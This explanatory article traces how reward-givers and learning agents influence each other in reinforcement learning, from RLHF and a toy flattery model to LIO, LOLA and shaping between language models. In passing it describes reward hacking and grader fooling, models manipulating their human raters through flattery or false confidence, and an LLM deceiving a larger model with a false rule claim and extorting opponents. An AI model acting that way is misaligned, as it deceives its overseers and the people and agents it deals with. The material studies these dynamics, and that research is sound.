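# How agents that give rewards and agents that seek them influence each other in reinforcement learning

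## The two roles and how each can change the other

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error which actions bring it the most reward. The agent may be a program that plays a game, a robot, or a language model that answers questions. The reward is a number that comes from a programmer who writes a scoring rule, a person who rates what the agent did, or another program that grades it. People who give rewards learn, tire, make mistakes and change their minds, and programs that give rewards are retrained, so what the learner does can change the rewards it gets later. The standard account leaves this out because it treats the source of rewards as a fixed part of the agent's surroundings.

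### Policy, reward and return

An agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose actions. Given the agent's situation, called the state, the policy assigns a probability to each available action. In current systems the policy is usually a neural network whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers, called parameters.

Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, explains the idea with a thermostat that must hold a room at 70°F. The state is the temperature, the actions are turning the heater on or off, and the reward is 1 when the room is within two degrees of the target and 0 otherwise. At first the thermostat switches the heater at random and the temperature swings wildly. Over many episodes it learns a sensible policy of turning the heater on when the room is cold and off when it is warm.

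The thermostat's aim is a high return, which is the sum of rewards over an episode, with later rewards usually given less weight. With a discount factor of 0.9, a reward of 1 that arrives two steps from now counts as 0.81. The return matters because the rewards for good actions often come late. Turning on the heater in a freezing room brings no reward for a while, so an agent that looked only at the next reward would have no reason to do it.

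Many systems improve their policy by a policy-gradient update, which Lambert reduces to one line:

Δθ ∝ Ψ · ∇ log π(a | s)

Here θ is the parameters and Δθ is the change to them. π(a | s) is the probability that the policy gives to action a in state s, and ∇ log π(a | s) is the direction to move the parameters to make that action more likely. Ψ is a score for how well things went, often the return minus an average return. The update makes the action more likely when Ψ is positive and less likely when it is negative. Suppose a language model gives two answers to one question and receives rewards of 0.9 and 0.5. Subtracting the average of 0.7 gives the first answer a Ψ of +0.2 and the second a Ψ of −0.2.

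The formula doesn't depend on why a score was high, so an answer that earned 0.9 by fooling the grader has the same Ψ as a correct answer that earned 0.9.

### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

A programmer can write the thermostat's reward in one line of code, but nobody can do that for a good summary or a helpful answer. For such tasks, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) derives the reward from human judgements. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies et al., 2023) breaks RLHF into three steps: collect judgements, fit a reward model to them, and train the policy on the reward model's output.

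In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), for example, the policy is a language model that summarises Reddit posts. For each post, the researchers sampled summaries from several sources, including the current policy, and sent pairs to human labellers, who judged which was better. They then trained a reward model, a network that takes a post and a summary and predicts the log odds that labellers would prefer that summary. Finally, they trained the policy by reinforcement learning, using the reward model's output as the reward. A team can then repeat the process by sending the new policy's summaries to the labellers.

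### Reward-givers and reward-seekers

A reward-giver is a party whose signals serve as reward, whether a person, a reward model, an auditor or another learning agent. The term appears in *Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents* (2020), where the giver learns an incentive function, a rule for how much to reward other agents for their actions. In RLHF the giver has two layers, the reward model that scores the policy's outputs and the labellers whose judgements are used to train the reward model. Distinguishing them is useful because a trick that raises the reward model's score may not impress any labeller.

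A reward-seeker is any agent whose behaviour is shaped by the rewards it receives, whether or not it thinks about reward. The thermostat is one, and so is a labeller who works for pay, so the same party can both give and seek rewards.

In the strict sense, a reward-seeking model represents its grader, meaning whatever scores its output, and acts on what it believes that grader rewards. Two language models might both flatter their users, one only because past updates made flattering phrases more probable, and the other because it believes its grader rewards flattery. Their answers may usually be identical. But if both have good evidence that the current grader penalises flattery, the strict seeker should stop at once, while the other may continue until new rewards have trained the habit out. Most results on mutual influence require only the broad sense of reward-seeking, so evidence that a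 model's behaviour follows reward is not yet evidence that the model represents its grader.

### Influence in both directions

The giver influences the seeker in a familiar way, through rewards that update the seeker's policy and so change how it acts. The seeker's influence on the giver takes more forms, because more than one thing about a giver can change.

The most obvious thing the reward-seeking agent can change is the rule for giving rewards. DeepMind's *Learning through human feedback* describes joint work with OpenAI in which a person compares pairs of clips, each one to two seconds long, of an agent's behaviour. Every choice helps train the network that supplies the agent's reward. The person can only compare what the agent does, so the agent's behaviour determines what the network can learn. This influence can be healthy. When the person sees an unwanted behaviour and picks the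 other clip, the reward rule improves.

An agent's behaviour can also change what the reward giver believes. Casper and colleagues point out that language models trained with RLHF can sound confident when they are wrong, and people may then rate them more highly. The labeller still wants true answers but has come to believe a false one, which correcting the facts would fix. A changed preference would remain after such a correction. For example, a user who has had months of praise from a chatbot may come to want praise, and will go on wanting it after learning that it was empty. The reward signal alone does not show which change has occurred, because the policy receives a higher number in both cases.

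Agents that give rewards also respond to rewards of their own. Casper and colleagues note that employers often pay evaluators per example, which gives them a reason to cut corners. A model whose answers take longer to check therefore lowers its evaluator's hourly earnings and increases the temptation to skim. *Mutual Reinforcement Learning* (2019) deliberately creates this kind of dependence by having a person and a machine act as reinforcement learners for each other, with each one's action serving as the other's reward.

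The seeker doesn't need to intend any of this. If a behaviour happens to lead the giver to give higher rewards, and those rewards arrive soon enough for the update to link them with the behaviour, ordinary learning will make the behaviour more common. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) includes a related concern among the debated pitfalls of RLHF, that an agent may have an incentive to manipulate its human teacher into giving feedback that is easier to optimise.

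### Why a fixed reward function hides half of this

The usual formalism is the Markov decision process, which Kaufmann and colleagues define by a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities of moving from one state to another, a reward function, a distribution over starting states and a discount factor. The reward function assigns a number to each pair of state and action, and that number stays the same throughout training. Lambert describes reward in the standard setting as a static part of the environment. The formalism therefore does not include a reward giver who learns or gets bored.

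The standard policy-gradient update does not account for the policy's influence on the giver's rule. The update aims to maximise the average return over all possible courses of events, each weighted by its probability under the policy. When Lambert differentiates this average with respect to the policy's parameters, the probabilities change but the return attached to each course of events stays fixed. This is correct for a thermostat, whose rule does not respond to the policy. But if the giver's rule shifts in response to the policy, the product rule adds a second term for the resulting change in reward, which the standard update omits.

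RLHF only partly relaxes the assumption. Kaufmann and colleagues observe that the policy trains in a non-stationary environment, because the reward model keeps changing alongside it, and they suggest learning rates that do not shrink to zero. This helps the policy adapt to a changing reward, but it leaves open whether the policy causes the changes.

A modeller can keep the reward function fixed by treating the reward giver's mind as part of the state. But the person's tastes then become one more thing the agent can adjust, and the best policy under this model may be one that makes the person easy to please. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) instead gives a person a separate reward function for each cognitive state. It defines each one, informally, as what a reward-learning method would produce if it were used to learn how the person in that state would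 evaluate things. These functions may differ, in which case "maximise the person's reward" does not specify a single goal until somebody decides which of them should count.

### A toy model of flattery

A small calculation illustrates how much the giver's response can matter. The equations are about the simplest that will work, the numbers are invented, and neither is based on data about real people or models.

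Let x be the share of a model's answers that flatter the user, and let y be the extra reward that a flattering answer earns over a plain one. In each round, x grows by x(1 − x)y and y grows by k(x − 0.5), where k describes how the giver changes. The factor x(1 − x) makes learning slow when nearly all answers are the same kind, because there is little to compare. With k = 0, the giver never changes. With k = 0.5, the giver grows used to flattery and raises the extra reward whenever more than half the answers flatter. With k = −0.5, the giver tires of flattery and lowers the extra reward in that case. Both updates use the values from the start of the round.

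All three runs begin at x = 0.6 and y = 0.2, so in the first round x rises by 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.048. Each cell below gives x, with y in brackets.

| Round | Fixed giver (k = 0) | Giver who grows used to flattery (k = 0.5) | Giver who tires of it (k = −0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.600 (0.200) | 0.600 (0.200) | 0.600 (0.200) |
| 1 | 0.648 (0.200) | 0.648 (0.250) | 0.648 (0.150) |
| 2 | 0.694 (0.200) | 0.705 (0.324) | 0.682 (0.076) |
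| 3 | 0.736 (0.200) | 0.772 (0.427) | 0.699 (−0.015) |
| 4 | 0.775 (0.200) | 0.847 (0.563) | 0.696 (−0.114) |
| 5 | 0.810 (0.200) | 0.920 (0.736) | 0.671 (−0.212) |
| 6 | 0.841 (0.200) | 0.974 (0.946) | 0.624 (−0.298) |

With the fixed giver, flattery increases by a little less each round. This growth is slow but not safe, because any constant bonus for flattery, however small, ends with almost nothing but flattery. Flattery grows faster with the giver who gets used to it. The gains in x increase from 0.048 in the first round to 0.075 in the fourth, and shrink after that only because few plain answers remain. Flattery's share reaches 0.974 in six rounds, compared with fifteen for the fixed giver. (The table stops at six because y soon passes 1, after which the equations push x above 1 and stop making sense.) If the run had begun at x = 0.4 and y = 0, the same giver's bonus would have turned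 negative and flattery would have declined faster and faster.

Flattery eventually declines if the giver tires of it. The bonus turns negative in round 3, when the share of flattering answers, x, peaks at about 0.70. By round 8, fewer than half the answers flatter. The correction overshoots, and x falls to 0.18 in round 13 before climbing again because the giver, now short of flattery, has begun to reward it. The only equilibrium with both kinds of answer present is x = 0.5 and y = 0, and under these equations x and y move around it in widening swings.

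After one round, x is 0.648 in all three runs. The giver's response reaches the seeker with a delay, so someone who observes the seeker's behaviour only briefly cannot tell whether the giver is fixed or changing.

### Equilibrium and commitment

The Nash equilibrium, a concept from game theory, is useful wherever both sides adapt. It is a set of policies, one for each agent, in which no agent can raise its expected return by changing only its own policy. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, warns that a game may have many equilibria and that some are bad for everyone, as in the prisoner's dilemma, where two suspects who inform on each other both serve longer than if both had kept silent.

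Commitment means that one side fixes its strategy first and the other responds. In a Stackelberg game, the first side, called the leader, chooses the strategy that gives it the best outcome once the follower makes its best response. The leader's advantage comes from foreseeing that response. Keeping to a fixed strategy is not enough, because the fixed giver in the flattery example also keeps to its rule, and that rule rewards flattery.

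## Agents that learn which rewards to give

Unlike the leader in a Stackelberg game, an agent that has only begun to learn cannot foresee how others will respond, so it must find out from experience which rewards lead them to act in ways that benefit it. *Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents* uses a small game called the Escape Room to show why ordinary reinforcement learning works poorly here.

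In the two-player version, each agent can stay at the start, go to a lever or go to a door. An agent that leaves through the door gets a reward of 10, but the door opens only if the other agent pulls the lever, which carries a penalty of 1. The best combined return is therefore 9, with 10 for the agent at the door and −1 for the agent at the lever, so neither gains by pulling the lever. Standard policy-gradient agents trained on the game either stayed at the start or walked to a closed door, which also carries a penalty of 1.

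### The delay between giving and benefiting

A natural fix is to add an action that transfers 2 units of reward from the sender to the other agent. If the agent at the door used it, the agent at the lever would end up with 1 and the agent at the door with 8, which is better for both than standing still.

Ordinary reinforcement learning has trouble finding this arrangement because the benefit of a gift comes too late. Suppose the second agent happens to pull the lever while exploring. If the first agent leaves without giving a gift, its return is 10, and if it gives one, its return is 8. The gift makes the second agent more likely to pull the lever in future, but only after that agent has updated its policy, usually many times over many episodes. The first agent's own update counts only rewards from the episode in which it gave the gift, so by that measure giving always lowers its return by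 2. The first agent therefore learns to stop giving, and the second then learns to leave the lever alone.

Agents with the extra action sometimes solved the game, but results varied widely between runs, whether gifts had a fixed size or could be any size up to 2. One way around the delay is to lengthen the giver's horizon. The researchers tried this in a one-sided version of the game, in which only one agent can give. The giver kept the same policy through many of the recipient's episodes, then learned from its average reward in a set of test episodes. Cooperation improved, but slowly, because each update to the giver's policy took many episodes.

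### Learning through the recipient's update

The researchers' own method, Learning to Incentivize Others (LIO), separates giving rewards from choosing actions. Each agent has an ordinary policy and a separate incentive function, a neural network that takes the agent's own observation and the other agents' actions as inputs and outputs the rewards the agent gives to the others. These rewards lie between zero and a cap of 2 or 3, depending on the game, so agents cannot use them to penalize each other.

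Each round of training begins with an episode in which the agents act and pay each other. At every step, recipient j gets its reward from the environment plus whatever the others give it:

r_j = r_j(env) + Σ r_i→j(o_i, a; η_i), summed over all other agents i

Here r_i→j is the reward that agent i gives agent j, o_i is what agent i observes, a is the other agents' actions, and η_i is the parameters of agent i's incentive function. The recipient then makes a policy-gradient update with learning rate β:

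θ̂_j = θ_j + β Σ_t G_t(η) ∇ log π_j(a_t | o_t)

G_t is the return from step t onward. It includes the incentives, so the recipient's new policy parameters θ̂_j depend on η.

Next, the agents play a fresh episode with their updated policies, which gives the giver its first evidence of what the incentives achieved. The giver adjusts its incentive function to increase

J_i = (return from the environment in the fresh episode) − α × (rewards given in the first episode)

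where α sets the price of giving. The incentives that agent i itself receives do not appear here, because its policy update already counts them.

The direction of the adjustment comes from the chain rule of calculus. Leaving aside the cost, which depends on η_i directly, the gradient is

∇J_i = Σ_j (∂θ̂_j/∂η_i)ᵀ (∂J_i/∂θ̂_j)

The first factor is how much the recipient's updated parameters change when the incentives change slightly, which the giver calculates by differentiating the recipient's update. The second is how much the giver's return changes when the recipient's parameters change, which the giver estimates from the fresh episode. In the Escape Room, a larger reward for pulling the lever makes the recipient more likely to go to the lever, and the giver can leave when the recipient is there, so the gradient increases the incentive. The calculation thus links an incentive given in one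 episode to its benefit in a later one.

This is bilevel optimisation, in which one optimisation problem contains another:

- Upper level: choose η to maximise J_giver(θ*(η)) − α × cost(η).
- Lower level: θ*(η) is the policy that maximises the recipient's return, given η.

An exact solution would require the recipient to finish learning each time the giver tried a new incentive function. LIO instead uses a single update to approximate the recipient's full response, and both agents then continue learning from their current state. This makes the method computationally practical but can miss effects that take longer to appear, so the LIO paper suggests differentiating through a series of updates instead. Bilevel treatments of RLHF have the same structure, with a reward model in place of the incentive function.

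### How large an incentive must be

The repeated Prisoner's Dilemma is simple enough for an exact calculation. In every round, two agents choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. The first number in each cell is Agent 1's payoff and the second is Agent 2's.

| | Agent 2 cooperates | Agent 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 cooperates | −1, −1 | −3, 0 |
| Agent 1 defects | 0, −3 | −2, −2 |

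Whatever Agent 1 does, Agent 2 gets 1 more by defecting than by cooperating. Suppose Agent 1 gives Agent 2 a reward of η_C for cooperating and η_D for defecting. If Agent 1 cooperates, Agent 2 does better by cooperating when −1 + η_C > 0 + η_D. If Agent 1 defects, the condition is −3 + η_C > −2 + η_D. Both conditions reduce to η_C − η_D > 1.

Agent 1's reward is 2 higher when Agent 2 cooperates than when Agent 2 defects (−1 instead of −3 if Agent 1 cooperates, and 0 instead of −2 if Agent 1 defects). Agent 1 would therefore benefit from giving Agent 2 an incentive of slightly more than 1 to cooperate, even if the full amount were subtracted from Agent 1's own reward.

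*Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents* includes a proof, based on two update rules, that two LIO agents converge to mutual cooperation in this game. Agent 2's probability of cooperating changes by a positive constant times (η_C − η_D − 1). Agent 1's update raises η_C and lowers η_D by a different positive constant times 2, the gain just calculated. The difference η_C − η_D therefore grows at a steady rate and eventually exceeds 1, after which Agent 2's probability of cooperating keeps rising. Agent 2's incentives have the same effect on Agent 1.

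Some invented numbers illustrate the timing. Suppose Agent 2 starts with a 0.5 probability of cooperating, both incentives start at 0, the constant in Agent 2's update is 0.1, and the gap widens by 0.2 per round. Cooperation first falls to 0.20 after five rounds because the gap is still too small. It returns to 0.5 after eleven rounds and reaches 1 after fifteen. A giver that judged its incentives by the first few rounds would wrongly conclude that they did not work.

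The proof omits the cost of giving rewards and allows η_D to be negative, which amounts to a fine for defecting. The experiments on this game also set the cost to zero, but agents could not fine each other. Over 20 runs, pairs of LIO agents came close to the total of −2 per round that mutual cooperation yields.

The result also depends on both agents being able to give rewards. When a LIO agent played with an ordinary policy-gradient learner, the LIO agent rewarded its partner for cooperating while defecting itself, and their combined reward from the game was about −3. An incentive just large enough to achieve this would raise the partner's own reward from −3 to −2, the same as it would get from mutual defection.

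### Division of labour in the Escape Room and Cleanup

In the Escape Room, LIO agents came close to the best possible combined return, even though the rewards they gave were deducted from their own returns. The best possible combined return is 9 with two players and 8 with three, where two agents must be at the lever to open the door. During training, the agents that ended up at the lever received rewards mainly for pulling it.

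In the one-sided version, a LIO giver paired with an ordinary learner soon brought the combined return close to 9, but the recipient's average reward was below the 0 it could have had by never moving. The giver's early rewards had taught the recipient to pull the lever. As the recipient explored less, it rarely tried staying put again, so the giver could offer less than the penalty for pulling the lever. A variant of the giver that reused the first episode instead of playing a new one earned less and gave more than it needed to.

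Cleanup is a harder test because the agents see only images of a small grid. Apples are worth 1 each and grow on one side of the grid, but they stop growing if waste builds up in a river on the other side. An agent that goes to the river to clear waste leaves the apples to its partner. The researchers compared LIO with actor-critic, a standard reinforcement learning method, and with agents designed to receive a penalty for earning more than others. In five runs, LIO agents collected significantly more apples than either group and came close to the score of a single central learner trained on the agents' joint reward. One LIO agent specialised in cleaning, while the other picked nearly all the apples and rewarded the cleaner. The actor-critic agents learned to clean but then competed for the apples.

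During training, the researchers tested the apple-picker's incentive function on scripted partners, one that cleared waste and another that fired its cleaning beam but missed. After 10,000, 30,000 and 35,000 episodes, the apple-picker gave considerably more reward for successful cleaning than for a miss. After 40,000, it rewarded misses too. The researchers think its real partner had stopped missing by then, so the apple-picker no longer saw the examples it needed to tell the two apart. A reward-giver that learns from a recipient's behaviour can therefore stop distinguishing good actions from bad ones when the recipient consistently acts well. In the Escape Room, the agents continued to explore at random, which kept the incentives accurate.

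### Influence through ordinary actions

Many settings have no channel for paying another agent. Opponent shaping covers these cases too, because an agent's ordinary actions also affect how much reward others get. LOLA, the method of *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (2017), was one of the first to use this. An ordinary learner chooses its parameters θ₁ to increase V₁(θ₁, θ₂), its expected return given the opponent's current parameters θ₂. A LOLA agent instead increases

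V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂)

where Δθ₂ is the opponent's next learning step. That step depends on θ₁, because the opponent learns from rewards that agent 1's behaviour helps to determine. LOLA differentiates through the step, much as LIO does.

*Proximal Learning With Opponent-Learning Awareness* (2022) recounts that LOLA agents learn tit-for-tat in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, usually cooperating if the other agent has just cooperated and defecting if it has just defected. Under the payoff table, a player who defects gains 1 in the current round but gets 2 less in the next round if the other player defects in reply. Defecting against tit-for-tat is therefore worthwhile only if the next round counts for less than half as much as the current one. Agent 1's next move acts as a reward of 2 for cooperation, whereas LIO needs to give a direct reward of just over 1.

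LOLA predicts the opponent's update, whereas LIO waits for the update and measures the result. A LIO agent can also change the rewards it gives without changing how it plays, while a LOLA agent has to use the same actions to earn reward and to influence its opponent. In the one-sided Escape Room, LOLA agents that were given a give-reward action found the cooperative solution in only 2 of 20 runs.

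LOLA's prediction is wrong when its opponent is another LOLA agent, because each assumes that the other is an ordinary learner. *COLA* (2022) calls this behaviour "arrogant", since each agent expects to shape the other without adapting in return. *Stable Opponent Shaping in Differentiable Games* (2018) attributes the failure to LOLA agents acting on the assumption that their opponent will respond. They can then move away from stable points where both should have stopped.

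### Gifts and reciprocity

*Gifting in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Lupu and Precup, 2020) appears to be a counterexample to the timing argument against give-reward actions, because it found a benefit from such an action with ordinary learners. Ten agents shared an orchard in which apples grow back more slowly as neighbouring apples disappear, and not at all in a patch the agents have stripped bare. Each agent could send a gift worth 1, split among all agents within range. Some agents gave gifts out of their own reward. Others drew on a fixed budget of 40 per episode, or on a budget that grew by 1 for every two apples they collected.

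Only the agents whose gifts were subtracted from their own reward avoided a long period of overharvesting. Their performance dipped briefly and reached its best level around episode 2,500, nearly 2,000 episodes before the rest. Agents that gave from a budget, and agents that could not give, depleted the orchard between roughly episodes 1,500 and 3,500 before they recovered.

These gifts probably did not work as incentives for restraint. The agents looked alike, could not observe each other's choices directly and gave to everyone in range, so they could hardly reward a particular good act. The gift-giving agents also started using a second beam, which removes other agents from the game for 25 steps, earlier than the agents without gifts did. Fewer agents then compete for apples, which is how the agents without gifts eventually recovered as well. Lupu and Precup call their analysis of the learning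 dynamics preliminary.

Gifts may work more easily in games where cooperation is stable once it starts. In the Stag Hunt, agents do best by hunting together, but an agent that hunts alone suffers a severe penalty, so agents often settle for safe foraging. *Emergent Prosociality in Multi-Agent Games Through Gifting* (2021) describes agents that give to each other early in training. The gifts lower the risk of hunting, and the agents then learn to hunt together. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, by contrast, an agent whose partner cooperates still gains by defecting, so the incentive to cooperate has to continue.

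Zhou, Hong and Kao (2024), in *Reciprocal Reward Influence Encourages Cooperation From Self-Interested Agents*, solve the timing problem in another way. They give an agent an immediate, built-in reward for returning favours and harms. Their agent, the Reciprocator, first estimates the influence of each action, meaning how much the action changes another agent's expected return compared with what the acting agent would do on average. It then keeps a running balance:

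B(t) = B(t − 1) + (the other's influence on the Reciprocator) − (the Reciprocator's influence on the other)

At each step, the Reciprocator gets an extra reward of

B(t − 1) × (the influence of its current action on the other)

If the balance is 3 and the Reciprocator's next action raises the other agent's expected return by 2, the extra reward is 6. If the balance is −3, an action that lowers the other agent's return by 2 also gives an extra reward of 6. Returning a favour reduces the balance, so the Reciprocator does not keep repaying it indefinitely. The other agent learns that helping the Reciprocator tends to increase its own return, while harming it does not.

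Zhou and colleagues compared the Reciprocator with other learners in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. One of these, model-free opponent shaping (MFOS), learns to steer its opponent by practising over many of the opponent's complete training runs. Constant mutual cooperation gives each player −1, and constant mutual defection gives each −2.

| Agent | Its reward against an ordinary learner | The ordinary learner's reward | Its reward against a copy of itself |
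|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary learner | −1.98 | −1.98 | −1.98 |
| LOLA | −1.30 | −1.52 | −1.09 |
| MFOS | −0.65 | −1.88 | −1.01 |
| Reciprocator | −1.03 | −1.06 | −1.06 |

All three shaping methods cooperate with agents using the same method, but they treat an ordinary learner very differently. MFOS gets the best score for itself and leaves the learner little better off than mutual defection would. The Reciprocator brings itself and the learner close to full cooperation. Against MFOS, the Reciprocator loses only slightly, scoring −1.06 to MFOS's −0.98.

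In Coins, a game in which each player can also pick up the other's coins, two Reciprocators each averaged about 8 points per 32 steps. A version of LOLA that has to estimate its opponent's policy scored about 2, but Zhou and colleagues took that figure from the LOLA researchers' earlier paper and did not rerun the method.

One objection is that the extra reward turns the dilemma into a different, more cooperative game. Zhou and colleagues reply that it rewards reciprocity, which includes punishment, and not cooperation for its own sake. That is true, but the designers still supplied the preference for reciprocity. The experiments show that such an agent can make self-interested learners cooperate, but not that a self-interested agent would learn to reciprocate unaided. LIO meets this harder standard in the games it was tested on, since its incentive function is trained only to increase the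 giver's return.

The Reciprocator's influence also rises and falls. Once an ordinary learner cooperates reliably, its actions are predictable, so their measured influence falls towards zero and the extra reward fades. The Reciprocator then begins to exploit the learner, which responds by defecting more. This restores the extra reward and brings cooperation back. Zhou and colleagues observed this cycle in their experiments.

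### What the giver has to know and pay

In its ideal form, LIO requires the giver to know the recipient's parameters and how the recipient updates them. In a decentralised variant, each agent instead estimates the others' policies from their behaviour and differentiates through an imagined update to those policies. This variant solved both versions of the Escape Room, though more slowly. Its agents must still observe or estimate what the recipients see, do and earn, and they assume that the recipients learn by policy gradient, which was true in the experiment.

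Outside such experiments, an agent often has to guess how its opponent learns. Zhou and colleagues point out that modern learners use a separate learning rate for each parameter, replay old experience in random order and add terms to their objective to encourage exploration. An agent that has to guess all this will predict its opponent's next update badly. *LOQA* (2024) describes a method that influences the opponent's estimates of how good each action is, but the method still differentiates through a model of the opponent's policy. MFOS needs no such model, but its designers must be able to reset opponents and retrain them from the beginning, which a real adversary would be unlikely to allow. The Reciprocator avoids both requirements, though in the experiments it could see the full state of the game and everyone's actions and rewards.

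The penalty for giving rewards matters as much as the giver's knowledge. The coefficient α sets how much of a gift's value is subtracted from the incentive function's objective. In the Escape Room α was 1, so the full value was subtracted, though the researchers had the function learn from this penalty at a tenth of the speed at which it learned from the benefit. In Cleanup α was 0.0001, so a gift worth 1 carried a penalty of only 0.0001. The researchers found the method sensitive to α. If α is too high, the incentives shrink to zero before the recipient has had time to respond, and if it is zero, the giver may hand out rewards that do no good. The division of labour in Cleanup is therefore evidence of what agents can do when giving carries almost no penalty, and does not show that the apple-picker would have rewarded its cleaner if it had to give up its own apples.

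Agents in LIO also cannot refuse the rewards that other agents give them. The LIO paper suggests that a more intelligent agent might accept some incentives and reject others. It leaves open how to stop an agent from using its incentive function to exploit others.

The computation needed for LIO's gradient grows in proportion to the number of agents, and the method solved an Escape Room with five agents. The size of each agent is a bigger obstacle for methods such as LOLA. Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) note in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* that LOLA's computation grows with the square of the number of parameters. For a model with 7 billion parameters, that square is about 5 × 10¹⁹.

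### Shaping between language models

Work from 2025 and 2026 avoids this obstacle by not using the derivative of the opponent's update. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi, 2025) returns to the idea of giving the shaping agent a longer horizon. Two copies of a language model with 2 billion parameters play repeated games. One updates after every 20-round episode, while the other, the shaper, updates only after five episodes, so its return includes the effects of its opponent's learning. The shaper's prompt contains the last moves and a count of all earlier outcomes.

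In a Prisoner's Dilemma, two ordinary learners each ended with 1.00 per round, the reward for mutual defection. A shaper, which influences how its opponent learns, received 3.96 per round and held its opponent to 0.10. It cooperated enough at first to keep its opponent cooperating, then gradually cooperated less. In a Stag Hunt, the same method raised both players' rewards from 1.30 to 3.96, because the shaper could do well only if its opponent did too. Shaping produced mutual cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma only after Garcia Segura and colleagues changed the shaper's rewards to make that its best outcome. Whether shaping helps or harms the other model therefore depends on what benefits the shaper. The evidence comes from one small model choosing between two single-word moves.

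Piche and colleagues trained language models with richer choices, including a game in which players exchange messages about how much they value some coins and then propose how to divide them. Ordinary reinforcement learning made every model they tried greedy, across several model families. This happened even to models that began by cooperating in the Prisoner's Dilemma. They then adapted a method called Advantage Alignment, which replaces the score Ψ in agent 1's policy-gradient update with

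A₁(t) + βγ A₂(t) × Σ γ^(t−k) A₁(k), summed over earlier steps k

A₁ and A₂ measure how much better than average a step turned out for each agent, γ is the discount factor, and β here sets the strength of the added term. This second term favours actions that help agent 2 if agent 1 has recently done well, and actions that hurt agent 2 if agent 1 has done badly. The sum closely resembles the Reciprocator's balance, but it measures how well agent 1 has done without separating out agent 2's influence.

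In the coin game, 7-billion-parameter models trained with Advantage Alignment averaged 41.6 when playing each other, compared with 27.5 for greedy learners. Models trained to maximise the players' total reward averaged 49.9 among themselves but only 17.5 against greedy opponents. Models trained with Advantage Alignment averaged 26.2 against greedy opponents, which earned 30.0. Piche and colleagues also trained new learners against fixed opponents. Against GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger OpenAI model running at low reasoning effort, a new learner found ways to take more than its share. The rules of rock-paper-scissors decided which player valued the coins more, and the learner sometimes claimed that scissors beat rock, which the larger model accepted. Against a model trained with Advantage Alignment, a new learner did best by cooperating.

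The method isn't yet dependable. Two of eight training runs ended in greedy play, and all three attempts with a different model family broke down into malformed text. During training, each agent also needs to know how well the other is doing at every step, which a rival's owner might not share.

In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) also do without that information. They trained small sequence models, which choose each move based on the whole history of the game, on a 100-round repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Each agent played half its games against another learner and half against a randomly drawn fixed strategy. It was not told which it was facing, so it had to work out its opponent's strategy during the game and adapt to it. Under these conditions, ordinary reinforcement learning led to cooperation. When Weis and colleagues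 removed the fixed opponents, or told each agent whom it was facing, the agents ended up defecting against each other.

Weis and colleagues traced the cause in further experiments. An agent that adapts within a game is open to extortion, in which its opponent rewards its cooperation just enough to maintain it and takes the larger share. They froze one such agent and trained another against it, and the second learned to extort the first. When two extortionists then learned by playing each other, each pushed the other to cooperate more, both within games and across training. Cooperation depends on symmetry here, as it does in LIO's Prisoner's Dilemma, where two givers reach mutual cooperation but a lone giver defects on its partner.

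In all three studies, two players influenced each other through their moves or messages, and none of the models had an incentive function for rewarding the other player.

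## What a reward-giver can gain from a predictable learner

The shaping agents described so far had to learn from experience how their rewards or moves affected a partner. A giver that already knows how its partner learns can plan its rewards in advance. Economists study a similar problem, in which a principal (the reward-giver, such as an employer) pays an agent (the reward-seeker, such as a worker) according to results. The payment rule is called a contract.

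### The best fixed payment

Suppose a giver gains 1 whenever a task succeeds. The worker can idle, which costs nothing and never succeeds. Moderate effort costs the worker 0.05 and succeeds half the time, and high effort costs 0.4 and always succeeds. The giver sees only whether the task succeeded, so it pays p for each success.

Moderate effort earns the worker 0.5p − 0.05 on average, which beats idling when p is above 0.1. High effort earns p − 0.4, which beats moderate effort when p is above 0.7. If the giver pays 0.1 (plus a tiny amount to break the tie), the task succeeds half the time and the giver keeps 0.9 from each success, for an average profit of 0.45 a round. If it pays 0.7, the task always succeeds but the profit is only 0.3. The best fixed payment is therefore 0.1.

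The profit of 0.45 is the giver's Stackelberg value, its payoff as the leader in a Stackelberg game. Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019), in *Strategizing against No-regret Learners*, define it for any two-player game as

V = max u_O(α, b), where b is a best response to α

Here u_O is the payoff of the leader, called the optimiser. α is the optimiser's strategy, possibly a random mix of actions, and b is the other side's action. V is never lower than the optimiser's payoff in a Nash equilibrium. In the example it is much higher, because a giver that could not commit would do best to pay nothing once the work was done, and a worker who foresaw this would not work.

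### Policy teaching

Most work takes more than one step, and a giver rarely knows how much effort each step takes the worker. Zhang and Parkes (2008), in *Enabling Environment Design via Active Indirect Elicitation*, study a multi-step version called policy teaching. An agent moves between states and has its own reward R(s) in each state s. An interested party wants it to follow a target policy and can attach an extra reward Δ(s) to each state. The extra rewards cannot be negative, and their expected discounted total must stay within a budget. The agent then plans as if its reward were R + Δ.

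If the giver knows R, it can calculate the cheapest Δ that makes the target policy better than any other by a small margin. The calculation relies on a condition from inverse reinforcement learning, which infers rewards from behaviour. A policy π is optimal for R if

(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹ R ≥ 0 for every action a

P_π holds the probabilities of moving between states under the policy, P_a holds the same probabilities for an agent that always takes action a, I is the identity matrix and γ is the discount factor. (I − γP_π)⁻¹R is the long-run value of each state under the policy. The condition therefore requires the policy's action in each state to lead to next states at least as valuable, on average, as those any other action leads to. Because the condition is linear in R, a standard linear program finds the smallest Δ.

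If the giver does not know the agent's reward function R, Zhang and Parkes look for any incentive that fits the budget and produces the target policy, rather than the smallest one. The giver guesses a reward function consistent with the agent's behaviour so far, offers an incentive that would work if the guess were right, and watches what the agent does. The search ends if the agent follows the target policy. Otherwise, the new behaviour gives another set of inequalities that rules out the guess and many reward functions near it.

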